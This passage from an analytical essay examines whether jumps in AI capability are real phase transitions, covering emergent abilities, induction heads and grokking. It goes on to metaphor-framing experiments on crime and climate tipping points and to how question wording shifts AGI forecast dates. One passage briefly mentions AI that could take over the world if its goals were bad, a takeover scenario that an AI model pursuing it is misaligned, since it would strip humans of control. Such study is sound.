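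Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on the GPT-3 family, using four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication. When they counted the wrong symbols in each answer, the same outputs improved smoothly with model size. When they asked many more questions, even the small models did better than chance under the strict rule. Their account also fits the 2022 list, in which GPT-3 could add three-digit numbers at 13 billion parameters but needed 175 billion for four or five digits.

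They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had identified in it appeared under two scoring rules, one that requires an exact match and one that gives credit only if the model's top choice is correct. This figure would mean more if we knew what share of all the results used those rules. LaMDA's jumps disappeared under a rule that accounts for the probability the model gave the right option. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks by counting an image as a success only if the error was below a cutoff they had chosen.

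### What the scoring rule leaves unexplained

Wei and colleagues had already warned in 2022 that strict scoring can hide gradual progress. But Wei later argued in the blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that for many tasks the strict score is the one people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 has no use for 37. This is right, but it is a claim about usefulness, and a model's usefulness can change abruptly without an abrupt change inside the model.

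Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares a model to an athlete in training. The height she can jump rises smoothly, but her chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply. Anyone who measured her jumps could predict when she would clear it. We often can't make this kind of prediction for a model, because we may not know the steps in a task until something has solved it. Wei similarly notes that OpenAI could predict some of GPT-4's results from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power, but could not predict other abilities even from models trained with half as much. The scoring rule may therefore explain a past sudden improvement without helping anyone forecast the next one.

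Some jumps also remain when the scoring rule changes. Wei shows one in a task of converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, where the jump also appears in the *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The loss falls whenever the model gives the right answer more probability. On some tasks, performance falls as models grow and then rises sharply. The formula p^L can't produce such a dip if p only rises. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, said in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* that jumps remain even in tasks with a single step. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some reported abilities were mirages, so these examples don't contradict them.

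Some tasks require a network of a minimum size. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval problem that a network cannot solve without enough layers, regardless of how its answers are scored. This threshold is natural, but it is easy to obtain because layers come in whole numbers.

Averaging scores across networks can also hide jumps. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), networks that differ only in their random starting values sometimes fall into two groups, one that has learned a skill and one that hasn't. If the share of successful networks rises slowly with network size, the average score rises slowly too, even though no single network has partly learned the skill. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the suddenness of emergent abilities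 as contested.

### Induction heads

The best evidence of abrupt change in language models comes from watching one model during training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied *transformers*, the type of network behind today's language models. Transformers contain "attention heads", which look back over the earlier text. An *induction head* finds the last place the current word appeared and predicts the word that followed it there. If "Harry Potter" appeared earlier, the induction head makes "Potter" more likely after the next "Harry".

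Induction heads form during a short period early in training, when the model also gets much better at using earlier text to predict later text and the loss curve shows a visible bump. The objection that sudden jumps come from the scoring rule is much weaker here, because loss gives partial credit. Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers. When they changed the design so that the heads could form sooner or later, the timing of the improvement shifted too, and when they disabled the heads in small models, much of the ability disappeared. Their evidence for large models was mostly correlational. Models with only one layer never went through the change, because an induction head needs information from a head in an earlier layer.

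*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a later experiment on a simpler task, in which the loss falls suddenly to almost zero as the induction heads form. The study also measures how much more a head attends to the correct earlier item than to the incorrect one. This difference is a good order parameter because it describes the mechanism and not just the result.

Both studies plot the change against training time, and it comes at a different time in each model, so neither study has a critical value in the physicist's sense. The timing of a sudden change can still be predictable, at least in a system simple enough to analyse. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that in a simplified transformer the wait before the change grows with the square of the length of text the model reads, so doubling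 the length roughly quadruples the wait.

### Grokking

In *grokking*, a network learns a general rule long after it has memorised its training examples. Alethea Power and colleagues reported it in 2022 in small networks learning clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 is 2 on a 12-hour clock. The network soon answers all its training questions correctly but does no better than chance on new ones. After much more training, its score on new questions climbs to nearly 100%.

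Some of the suddenness is only in the network's measured performance. In a related task that Windows on Theory describes, the network's errors dropped abruptly, but the weights it needed for the solution had already been growing gradually. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore sets a stricter test for calling grokking a phase transition. Researchers should find a quantity other than the test score that separates memorising from knowing the rule, and show that it changes more sharply in larger systems.

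In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closest to doing this. They kept the network the same and enlarged the task, using clocks with up to 397 hours. Their control parameter was the share of all possible sums that they put in the training set. Their order parameter measured how much of the network's internal activity was concentrated in its five strongest patterns. They trained 50 networks for each combination of clock size and share.

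As the clocks got larger, the order parameter rose more steeply, and the curves for a statistic describing the spread of the 50 results crossed near the same point for every size. This put the critical value at about 0.39. A second round, with larger clocks and more closely spaced shares, put it at about 0.42. In a smooth change, the variation among networks near that point should level off as the system grows, but a curve that kept growing fitted the measurements much better.

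This is real evidence for a phase transition, with some limits. Bi and colleagues compared the data with only one formula for levelling off, and their networks all had the same design. They also couldn't tell whether the transition was abrupt or continuous. One statistic suggested an abrupt transition at the largest sizes, but the networks did not split into two groups, as they should if two regimes coexist like ice and water. Because the researchers measured only the final state of each network, their critical value is an estimate of how much data a network needs and can't be used to predict when during training it will suddenly improve.

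Two studies from April 2026 followed the change over time. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* tracks bursts in the signals that adjust a network's weights, and calculates an exponent from how the largest bursts grow with the size of the network. The exponent rose gradually from 0.90 to 1.20 during training and passed 1, the proposed critical value, around the time of grokking. *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* extends the method to other networks. To compare training runs, it aligns them by the moment each one grokked, which is known only afterwards. The method therefore describes the change well, but it has not yet been shown to forecast one.

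A third possible control parameter is *weight decay*, a setting that keeps shrinking a network's weights during training. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) estimates a critical value for it from 210 runs of small networks. The paper's test of whether the transition sharpens with size used only three settings, and the paper calls it "underpowered".

### A small model learns to spell

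In November 2025 Hong and Hong looked for a phase transition in ordinary language. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters on about 1.1 million characters of Shakespeare, one letter at a time, and repeated this with five different random starts. They had it write text at intervals over 600 rounds of training and marked each word as correct if it appears in Shakespeare and incorrect otherwise.

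Between rounds 230 and 250, several statistics shifted together. The average length of correct words began to rise steeply, from about 1.5 letters to 2.5. The variety of incorrect words peaked and then collapsed. The model began writing "you" where it had written "y" and "yo". The loss curve stayed smooth throughout. Hong and Hong conclude that the model reorganised itself in a way that did not show up in the loss.

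The scoring rule could explain much of this. A word counts as correct only if every letter is right, so smooth progress on letters would produce a steeper rise in correct words, and we would expect a smooth loss curve. A shift to longer words could also explain the peak in incorrect words. There are only 26 possible one-letter words but 17,576 possible three-letter ones, so the model has many more ways to get longer words wrong.

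Their main order parameter has a similar problem. They divided the text into windows of 21 words, counted the correct words in each, and divided the variance of these counts by their mean. A ratio near 1 suggests random scatter, and a lower one suggests regularity. The ratio for correct words fell from about 1 to well below it, while the ratio for incorrect words rose from well below 1 to about 1, which they took as a sign of reorganisation. But if each word is correct with probability q, independently of the others, the mean is 21q and the variance is 21q(1 − q), so the ratio is 1 − q for correct words and q for incorrect ones. As q rises from 0.1 to 0.8, the first ratio falls from 0.9 to 0.2 and the second rises from 0.1 to 0.8. The ratios would therefore swap even if the model improved at a steady pace.

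This does not explain why the ratio for correct words briefly moved back towards 1 during the change, or why the shift came at the same time in all five runs. Still, Hong and Hong found a steep stretch in only one model, and found no critical value that holds for other models. They list the single model size as a limitation and recommend the kind of test across sizes that Bi and colleagues later applied to grokking.

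### From a skill to a society

Even a real phase transition in a network need not affect anyone outside the laboratory. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form abruptly in language models of every size they studied, provided the models had more than one layer. This happens early in training, so people who use the finished model never see it.

Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a hypothesis that language consists of many small, separate skills, each of which a network either has or lacks. If a network gains thousands of these skills at different times, its overall performance rises smoothly even though it acquires each skill suddenly.

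A jump in one skill has a large effect on a task only when the model already does the rest of the task well. Suppose a job takes ten steps, and a model does nine of them with 99% accuracy each but the tenth with only 10%. It completes the job 9% of the time. If its accuracy on the tenth step jumps to 99%, it completes the job 90% of the time, and an employer may well start to use it. But if its accuracy on each of the other nine steps is only 80%, the same jump raises its success rate from about 1% to 13%, and the employer will probably see no reason to change anything.

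For society to change abruptly, many jobs would also have to depend on the same missing skill, and people would have to be able to use the new model without first rebuilding their workplaces, as the owners of steam-powered factories had to. Neither condition would have to hold if AI research depended on the missing skill, because a few companies could use it at once, and it might push r above 1. A dangerous skill could also do harm even if only a few people used it.

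Social change can be fairly quick without any jump in skill. In an example from Wei and colleagues, GPT-3's score on a general-knowledge quiz rose smoothly and predictably with model size, but the largest version beat the specialised systems that researchers had built for that quiz. The threshold that mattered to researchers was the score of the best rival system, and results like this one helped persuade them to stop building a separate model for each task and to work on general-purpose ones.

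## Experiments on how metaphors and thresholds affect judgement

If words such as "threshold" and "transition" shape what people expect of AI, changing the word should change the expectation. Psychologists can test this by giving two groups texts that differ only in one metaphor. The best-known tests are about crime. Climate researchers have run similar tests on tipping points, and economists have studied how groups behave with and without knowing where a dangerous threshold lies.

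### Crime as a beast or a virus

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, asked 485 students how the fictional city of Addison should reduce crime. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city. The crime figures were the same in both versions. In the beast group, 74% of the answers called for enforcement, such as more police or tougher sentences. In the virus group, 56% did, and more students suggested reforms such as better schools. When asked what had influenced their answer, 15 students named the metaphor, while most cited the statistics.

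Four further experiments, run online, varied the wording and the task:

| Experiment | Where the image appeared | Answers counted | Enforcement, beast group | Enforcement, virus group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Throughout the text | 455 | 74% | 56% |
| 2 | One word in the first sentence | 246 | 71% | 54% |
| 3 | Not in the text, but participants first gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" | 220 | 64% | 65% |
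| 4 | One word in the first sentence | 178 | 40% | 22% |
| 5 | One word in the last sentence | 172 | 31% | 36% |

(In the last two experiments, participants chose which issue to investigate before proposing a solution.)

In the third experiment, the word "beast" had no effect when it wasn't describing crime, so it probably doesn't work simply by making people think of hunting and cages. In the last two experiments, the metaphor had an effect when it came before the facts but not when it came after them. Thibodeau and Boroditsky conclude that a metaphor works by shaping how people interpret what they read next. If they are right, the image of AI approaching a line should most affect people who are new to the subject.

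*Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013) reports a second set of experiments, in which the metaphor still affected people's choices when they picked from a list of policies instead of thinking of their own.

### A failed replication and a disputed answer

These experiments compared one metaphor with another and had no neutral version to show what people would have said without either. *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) added a neutral version, "Crime is a problem". It also tested versions of the text without other images that suited both a beast and a virus, such as the city's weakened "defense systems".

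In four experiments, one with 253 people in the Netherlands and three with 259, 252 and 1,026 people in the United States, the metaphor made no difference. In the largest, each person was scored from 0 (both of their top two choices were reforms) to 2 (both were enforcement). The average was 1.05 for people who read about crime as a beast, 1.09 for those who read about it as a virus and 1.10 for those who read the neutral version. Reading about crime did change people's choices, whatever the wording. In the first American experiment, the average moved toward enforcement, from 0.75 before reading to 1.15 afterwards.

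Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015). They blamed the policy of neighbourhood watch programmes and community outreach, one of the five on the list. In 2011, people had rated it 59 on a scale from reform (0) to enforcement (100), but by 2014 a new group of raters gave it 37. Thibodeau and Boroditsky combined data from Steen's largest experiment with data from a new experiment of their own. When they counted the policy as a reform, the beast group chose enforcement 34.0% of the time and the virus group 29.6%. Under the old classification, the effect reversed, and the virus group chose enforcement more often.

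That difference comes entirely from the disputed policy. Among people who chose one of the other four policies, 43% of each group picked enforcement. Reclassifying an answer after seeing the results is risky even with a good reason, and the 2011 rating came from only 35 people.

A second new experiment is better evidence, because it left out the disputed policy. In it, 521 people chose between more street patrols and school reform, and 61.0% of the beast group chose patrols, compared with 53.4% of the virus group. The metaphor still had an effect, but it was less than half as large as in 2011, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 25. Political party made nearly three times as much difference, with 70.7% of Republicans and 48.8% of Democrats choosing patrols. In 2011, Thibodeau and Boroditsky reported that the metaphor made more difference than party.

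Other researchers have found the effect, as in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*. So the effect is probably real, but it is small and depends on details of the test.

### What 91 studies found

*Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) combined 91 studies that compared a political metaphor with a neutral version, with 34,783 participants in total. Overall, the two groups' averages differed by 0.11 standard deviations (*d* = 0.11), which would put the average person who read the metaphor at about the 54th percentile of those who did not.

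The average effect was only 0.04 when researchers varied metaphorical words, but 0.22 when they varied metaphorical concepts, where the whole message treats one subject as if it were another. Election coverage that is all about who is winning does this, even if it never uses the word "race". Effects were larger on beliefs (0.29) than on attitudes (0.10), and there was no reliable effect on what people intended to do.

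Even these figures may be a little high, since studies in journals found an average effect of 0.13 and studies published elsewhere only 0.05. (Burgers also worked on the failed replication, so the two are not entirely independent.)

The beast and virus experiments of 2011 are not among the 91, because they had no neutral version. Comparing their results directly with the average would also be unfair, because two metaphors that pull in opposite directions produce a gap about twice as large as either would against a neutral text. The gap between 74% and 56% corresponds to a d of about 0.5, or perhaps 0.25 for each metaphor, which is still six times the average for metaphorical words.

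For AI, this suggests that the word "threshold" in a headline has very little effect on readers by itself. A whole article about AI approaching a line, after which everything is different, is more like a metaphorical concept and could have more effect. But such an article usually gives reasons too, and readers may find those convincing, so it would be hard to tell how much of the effect came from the image. Expectations about when and how AI will change the world are beliefs, so they may shift more easily than opinions about what governments should do.

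### Tipping points and concern about the climate

Climate communication offers the closest tested parallel, because scientists can describe warming either as a steady rise or as an approach to tipping points. The argument for talking about tipping points is that people otherwise expect slow change and feel safe. In *Missing the (tipping) point*, Nadeau, Milkoreit and colleagues (2024) quote a 2008 paper in which the climate scientist Timothy Lenton and his co-authors warned that "smooth projections" could lull society into "a false sense of security".

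Bellamy (2023) describes an early study of 404 people who saw *The Day After Tomorrow*, a film in which an Atlantic current shuts down. Afterwards, they were more concerned about climate change in general but thought abrupt changes were less likely and further away than before. Perhaps the film made abrupt change seem fictional.

One experiment came close to comparing a threshold with a gradual transition. Some of its 381 participants, recruited in Germany, read that unchecked emissions would change the climate continuously, and saw a straight-line graph. Others read that the climate would change abruptly once warming passed certain thresholds, and saw a graph that curved upwards. Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025), in *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, cite the experiment as equivocal evidence on whether the phrase "tipping points" leads people to act.

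On a scale from 1 to 7, people who had read about climate thresholds rated the likelihood of abrupt change at 5.6, against 4.8 for those who had read about continuous change. But they were no more worried about the climate, felt no more helpless, and did not consider the consequences more catastrophic or less controllable. Both groups offered environmental organisations about €7 more of a possible €50 prize than people who had read nothing, so reading about future change seemed to affect the amount offered more than whether that change was described as abrupt or continuous.

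Many of these participants were already very worried, which left little room for the threshold to worry them further. Nadeau and colleagues used a broader sample of 851 Norwegians. They gave one group a two-to-three-minute text about tipping points and another group a text of the same length about climate change in general. The tipping-point text raised concern slightly more, but the effects were very small. Beforehand, only 13% of participants could give a correct example or feature of a tipping point, yet just 27% of those who read about tipping points agreed that the text had told them something new.

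A few minutes of reading may be too weak a test. Nadeau and colleagues also describe a game in which scientists and representatives of campaigning organisations simulated negotiations about tipping points. The players' questionnaire answers did not change significantly, although their comments suggested that they had become more concerned.

### The argument that the phrase confuses people

Kopp and colleagues think climate researchers should use the phrase "tipping point" much less often, because it covers too many different things. Ice-sheet loss is self-amplifying and irreversible, but it is not abrupt by human standards. The summer melting of Arctic sea ice was the first tipping point that climate scientists proposed, but it now seems neither self-amplifying nor irreversible. In some climate models, the Atlantic current collapses in one run and survives in another with identical emissions.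 There may then be no single temperature at which the current tips, and the word "point" implies too much precision.

They also argue that tipping points are badly suited to prompting political action. Governments tend to act after a visible crisis, such as a flood, but a tipping point is abstract and hard to recognise even while it is happening.

Their third complaint is that people confuse chosen thresholds with natural ones. Governments chose 1.5°C of warming as a target for several reasons, including the harm to vulnerable countries. No known physical process makes catastrophe begin at 1.5°C, yet people speak of "the 1.5°C tipping point", and surveys and interviews in 2017 found the same confusion among participants in international climate negotiations. Kopp and colleagues fear that some people may give up once warming passes 1.5°C, and that others may stop trusting scientists when nothing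 dramatic happens.

Much of this is reasoning about how people are likely to react, and Kopp and colleagues call several of their claims testable hypotheses. The experiments support their doubt that talk of tipping points creates urgency, because it added little or nothing to people's concern. But readers felt no more helpless, at least after a short text, so the experiments do not support the fear that the phrase creates a sense of doom. Both the phrase's defenders and its critics seem to have overestimated its effect on ordinary readers.

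Defenders of threshold language can still reasonably reply that if the Greenland ice sheet can pass a point beyond which it will go on melting, people ought to know, whether or not the news makes them act. Kopp and colleagues agree that such changes matter and deserve study, but prefer to describe each one by its own features, such as whether it is abrupt or reversible. This approach would also suit writers on AI, because "progress will speed up and we may not be able to slow it" is easier to check than "we are near the threshold".

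### Why a known line helps a group to cooperate

A threshold can also affect behaviour by changing people's incentives. Suppose ten players each have £20 to spend and another £20 that they could lose. Each may put any part of the spending money into a common pot, and contributions are not refunded. Every player keeps the other £20 if the pot reaches £100 and loses it otherwise.

If each player expects the others to put in £10, even a selfish player has no reason to cheat, because holding back £1 would save £1 and lose £20. The players still have to trust each other, because if the rest give nothing, one person's £10 is wasted.

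Now suppose nobody knows the required amount, only that it is equally likely to be anywhere between £50 and £150. Within that range, each extra pound lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That reduction is worth 20p to the player who pays the pound and £2 to the whole group, so the group would do best to fill the pot to £150. But each player gains only 20p from paying £1, so each does better by letting the others pay. If everyone does this, the pot stays empty and they all lose their £20.

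| What the players know about the required amount | Value of an extra £1 to the player who pays it | Value to the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| Between £95 and £105 | £2.00 | £20 |
| Between £90 and £110 | £1.00 | £10 |
| Between £75 and £125 | £0.40 | £4 |
| Between £50 and £150 | £0.20 | £2 |

Cooperation is in each player's own interest as long as the range is narrower than £20, so the amount of uncertainty also has a critical value. Uncertainty about the size of the loss is much less harmful. If the loss is equally likely to be £10 or £30, the average is still £20, so the calculation is the same for players who care only about the average.

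The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this reasoning in laboratory experiments, published in 2012 and 2014, in which groups of ten played for real money. When players knew the threshold, most groups avoided the loss. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference, but when the threshold could lie anywhere in a wide range, cooperation broke down. The later experiments varied the width of that range. Groups often succeeded when it was below a certain width and almost always failed when it was above it.

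The range of uncertainty about climate thresholds is wide. Kopp and colleagues cite an estimate that the Atlantic current might tip anywhere between 1.4°C and 8°C of warming. They also point out that if scientists knew disaster would strike at exactly 1.50°C, governments would have good reason to make enormous efforts to stop warming at 1.49°C.

The uncertainty is at least as bad for AI, since estimates of r, the ratio that determines whether AI research speeds itself up, fall on both sides of the critical value. If several companies believe that a dangerous threshold exists but have no idea where it is, each can tell itself that its next model probably won't cross it and that stopping alone would achieve little. Even warnings that every company believed would then do little to restrain them.

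An agreed threshold can replace an uncertain natural one, but only if crossing it has known consequences. In the game, players pay because missing the target costs them £20, not just because a target has been announced. Drivers may not know what blood alcohol level would make them crash, but they know the legal limit and the penalty. Similarly, an agreed limit on AI would need its own penalty, since the natural danger is too uncertain to deter people from crossing it. Real companies and governments can also negotiate, watch each other and retaliate, which players in the simple game cannot do, so the game probably makes cooperation look harder than it is.

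### The missing experiment on AI

In a 2020 experiment with 260 people, Pranav Khadpe and colleagues described the same chatbot using different metaphors, such as a toddler or a trained professional. A person was secretly writing the chatbot's replies, so its ability did not depend on the description. Participants rated the chatbot more highly after using it if the metaphor had led them to expect less. A metaphor can therefore shape what people expect of an AI product and how they judge it after using it, at least when they use it for only a few minutes.

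Nobody appears to have published an experiment that describes the future of AI as a threshold to one group and as a gradual transition to another. The claim that this choice of description shapes people's expectations therefore rests on experiments about other topics, mainly crime and climate change.

People who read that climate change would be abrupt came to expect abrupt change. Of the climate results, this is the most likely to carry over to AI, since there is no obvious reason why AI should be different. It is less certain that reading about abrupt change would also have no effect on people's concern about AI. Most people already think of climate change as harmful, and it is harmful whether it comes quickly or slowly. Opinions about AI are less settled, and gradual change might sound harmless or even pleasant to someone who would be alarmed by abrupt change. The image of abrupt change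 could therefore matter more for AI than for the climate.

Results from the general public also may not apply to the experts who make decisions about AI. These experts know the subject and read long arguments rather than one paragraph. If metaphors mainly influence people who know few facts about a subject, they should influence experts less. But experts also choose the wording of plans and laws, and that wording can have consequences even if it changes nobody's mind.

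The missing experiment would be easy to design. Every participant would read the same information about AI's progress. One group would then read that AI will cross a threshold, another that it will change the world gradually, and a third would read neither claim. Researchers would ask when participants expect large effects, how sure they are, and what they want governments to do. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.11, the average in Brugman's collection, the experiment would need about 1,300 people in each group. Detecting an effect of 0.04, the average for metaphorical words, would take nearly 10,000 in each group, so a small study that found no effect would be only weak evidence that there is none.

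## Surveys and forecasts: how the wording of the event moves the date

A forecast that names a year assumes that the event will happen within a single year and that people will be able to tell when it has. In October 2026 the investor Nathan Benaich published his annual *State of AI Report*, and the last of its nine predictions for the next twelve months was "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?") that Benaich did not define AGI. Benaich is stricter than most forecasters, since he grades himself every year and marked only two of his previous ten predictions as fully correct, but he will have no definition to grade this one against. Some people claimed in April 2025 that AGI had arrived, and by their standards the prediction has already come true.

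### One survey, two dates

Even when forecasters are given a definition of the event, its wording can greatly affect the date they predict. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, all of whom had recently published in leading AI journals and conferences. Grace and colleagues used two wordings to ask when AI would outperform people at everything.

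One version of the question, which 1,714 people answered, asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other, which 774 people answered, asked when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both versions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption".

| | Every task | Every occupation |
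|---|---|---|
| 10% chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance by | 2047 | 2116 |
| 50% chance by, in the 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |
| 50% chance by, in the 2016 survey | 2061 | 2136 |

The second date is 69 years after the first, but it should be no later. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation.

Grace and colleagues do not know why. They note that only the task question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupation question also came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after people had named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. An earlier version of the paper, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), adds that people may have thought of physical work only when they read about occupations, or may have forecast adoption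 despite being told not to.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, makes that last mistake. It describes the 2116 date as one that requires economic deployment as well as capability, although people were told to ignore deployment when answering the question.

The later date may be the better forecast. Both questions ask about *everything*, so the answer depends on the hardest case, and the people who answered about occupations had just been made to think of one. An earlier survey suggests how much the hardest cases matter. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 when AI would be able to do various shares of the tasks that people are paid to do. The median answer gave a 50% chance that AI could do 90%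 of these tasks within 25 years and 99% within 50. The median participant thought 21.5% of tasks could already be automated, so the first 25 years covered almost 70 percentage points and the next 25 only nine.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

Grace and colleagues also varied the form of the question. They gave half the participants a probability, such as 50%, and asked for the year. They gave the other half a number of years and asked for the probability. For the task question, answers from participants asked for a year put a 50% chance at 17 years, and answers from those asked for a probability put it at 34.

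Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives the median raw answers:

| | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years | Chance within a longer period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 20 | 30% | 50% (40 years) |
| Every occupation | 70 | 2% | 10% (50 years) |

A typical person who was asked to name a year thought machines had an even chance of doing every task within 20 years, while a typical person who was asked about 20 years thought the chance was only 30%. People who saw the periods 10, 20 and 40 years may have taken them as a hint about what was reasonable, but we can't tell from the survey.

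Adamczewski combined the answers about tasks and occupations and got a median of 2073. He prefers to report a range, from a 20% chance by 2048 to an 80% chance by 2103. Reporting a range is more honest than giving a single year, but combining the questions hides how much their answers differed. Even within the occupation question, an average describes few respondents, because the probabilities they gave for 2080 and 2100 clustered near 0% and near 100%.

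Most readers never learn of the later date. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cite the survey and found that seven gave either date. Six of those gave only the earlier date, for tasks, and one gave both.

Wording can affect estimates of small probabilities much more. The forum essay *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes a 2023 study in which members of the public put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5% when they answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", their median estimate was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. AI researchers are more used to numbers, but the 69-year gap suggests that this only partly protects them from the effects of wording.

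### What has changed since 2023

The 2023 survey is now mainly of historical interest. Its participants expected AI to need 27 years to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, such as the Millennium Prize problems, but only 24 years to do every task, even though that includes mathematics. The mathematics milestone came early. By August 2026 AI had helped to solve the Jacobian conjecture, a problem of similar standing, although people still do most jobs.

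The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes what appears to be the most recent large expert survey of AGI dates, which took place in April and May 2026. The institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry, along with *superforecasters*, who have unusually good records in forecasting competitions.

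Its definition of AGI is much more precise than Benaich's. A commercially available system must outperform nine out of ten professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047.

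The words "if that happens" are easy to lose. An 80% chance that AGI comes at all, and a 50% chance that it comes by 2050 if it does, make a 40% chance by 2050. The unconditional median would be in the late 2050s. (This is rough, because the two medians come from separate answers.)

The two surveys asked different people about different events, so 2050 does not mean that experts have moved their forecasts three years later since 2023. The event in the 2026 article is also somewhat unclear, because a footnote defines AGI as a system that beats the *top* human performance on most non-physical work, a higher standard than beating nine professionals out of ten.

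### Who decides that it has happened

Forecasting platforms have to settle their questions, so they need rules for deciding when the answer is yes. Metaculus, where anybody can submit forecasts, defines AGI by a list of tests. Its median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues. They argue that such lists make the target narrower and easier to reach, so platforms will tend to give earlier dates than surveys with broader definitions.

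A list of requirements can also make the date later. One Metaculus question requires the system to assemble a model car, so AI could transform office work without meeting the question's criteria if robots still had trouble with small parts.

The Forecasting Research Institute lets its panel judge the outcome instead, which allows broader definitions but changes what people are forecasting. In one question, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, and asked what share of the panel would say that each description fitted best. *A major flaw* objects that respondents could not choose "none of these", so anyone who expected less progress than the slow scenario described would have to be counted as expecting slow progress.

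The institute first reported the results as the chance of each scenario, but reworded this after criticism, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP* (2025). In the report's current wording, the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose rapid progress. That is not the same as a 23% chance of rapid progress. If every forecaster were certain that 23 of 100 panelists would choose "rapid" whatever happened, the answer would be 23%, but nobody would expect a majority to choose it.

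### A careful definition and what people read into it

In *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, METR (2025) tried to avoid the term AGI. With the Forecasting Research Institute, it asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters whether the pace of AI progress would triple before 2029.

They measured progress in *effective compute*, which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Progress would count as three times as fast if effective compute grew by the same factor in some two-year period as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

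"Three times as fast" is a stricter condition than it may sound. Suppose effective compute had grown tenfold a year, or a millionfold in six years. To grow a millionfold in two years, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year. A reader who took "three times as fast" to mean thirtyfold a year would be forecasting a far more likely event.

Applying the definition also requires someone to judge when an old algorithm with more computing power would match a new model. No single test covers models of such different ability, so METR relied on an imaginary panel of experts who would compare the models' economic value. The measurement therefore retained some of the vagueness of "AGI".

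The median expert gave the acceleration a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. METR found signs that participants had still understood the terms differently. In their written reasons, experts mostly took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while superforecasters were split on this. The two groups also disagreed about four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year. The experts' median estimate was above 18% for each event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained when both groups were told to assume the acceleration.

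With 18 participants, these medians could easily have come out differently. But the written reasons suggest why a better definition didn't bring the groups into agreement. The definition specified how fast the models would improve, and each group made its own assumptions about the rest of the world.

### Legg's date and Ord's

Forecasts by well-known individuals differ in the same way. In November 2026, Digg reported that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%. By minimal AGI he means, roughly, an AI that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can. In his essay for Forethought, Ord forecasts the arrival of AI that could take over the world if its goals were bad and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, which leaves a 10% chance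 that it comes within three years of early 2026.

The table sets both beside other forecasts that Ord quotes.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | Minimal AGI | Over 50% before 2028 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person | Median 2032 |
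| Toby Ord | Transformative AI | Median 2038 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |

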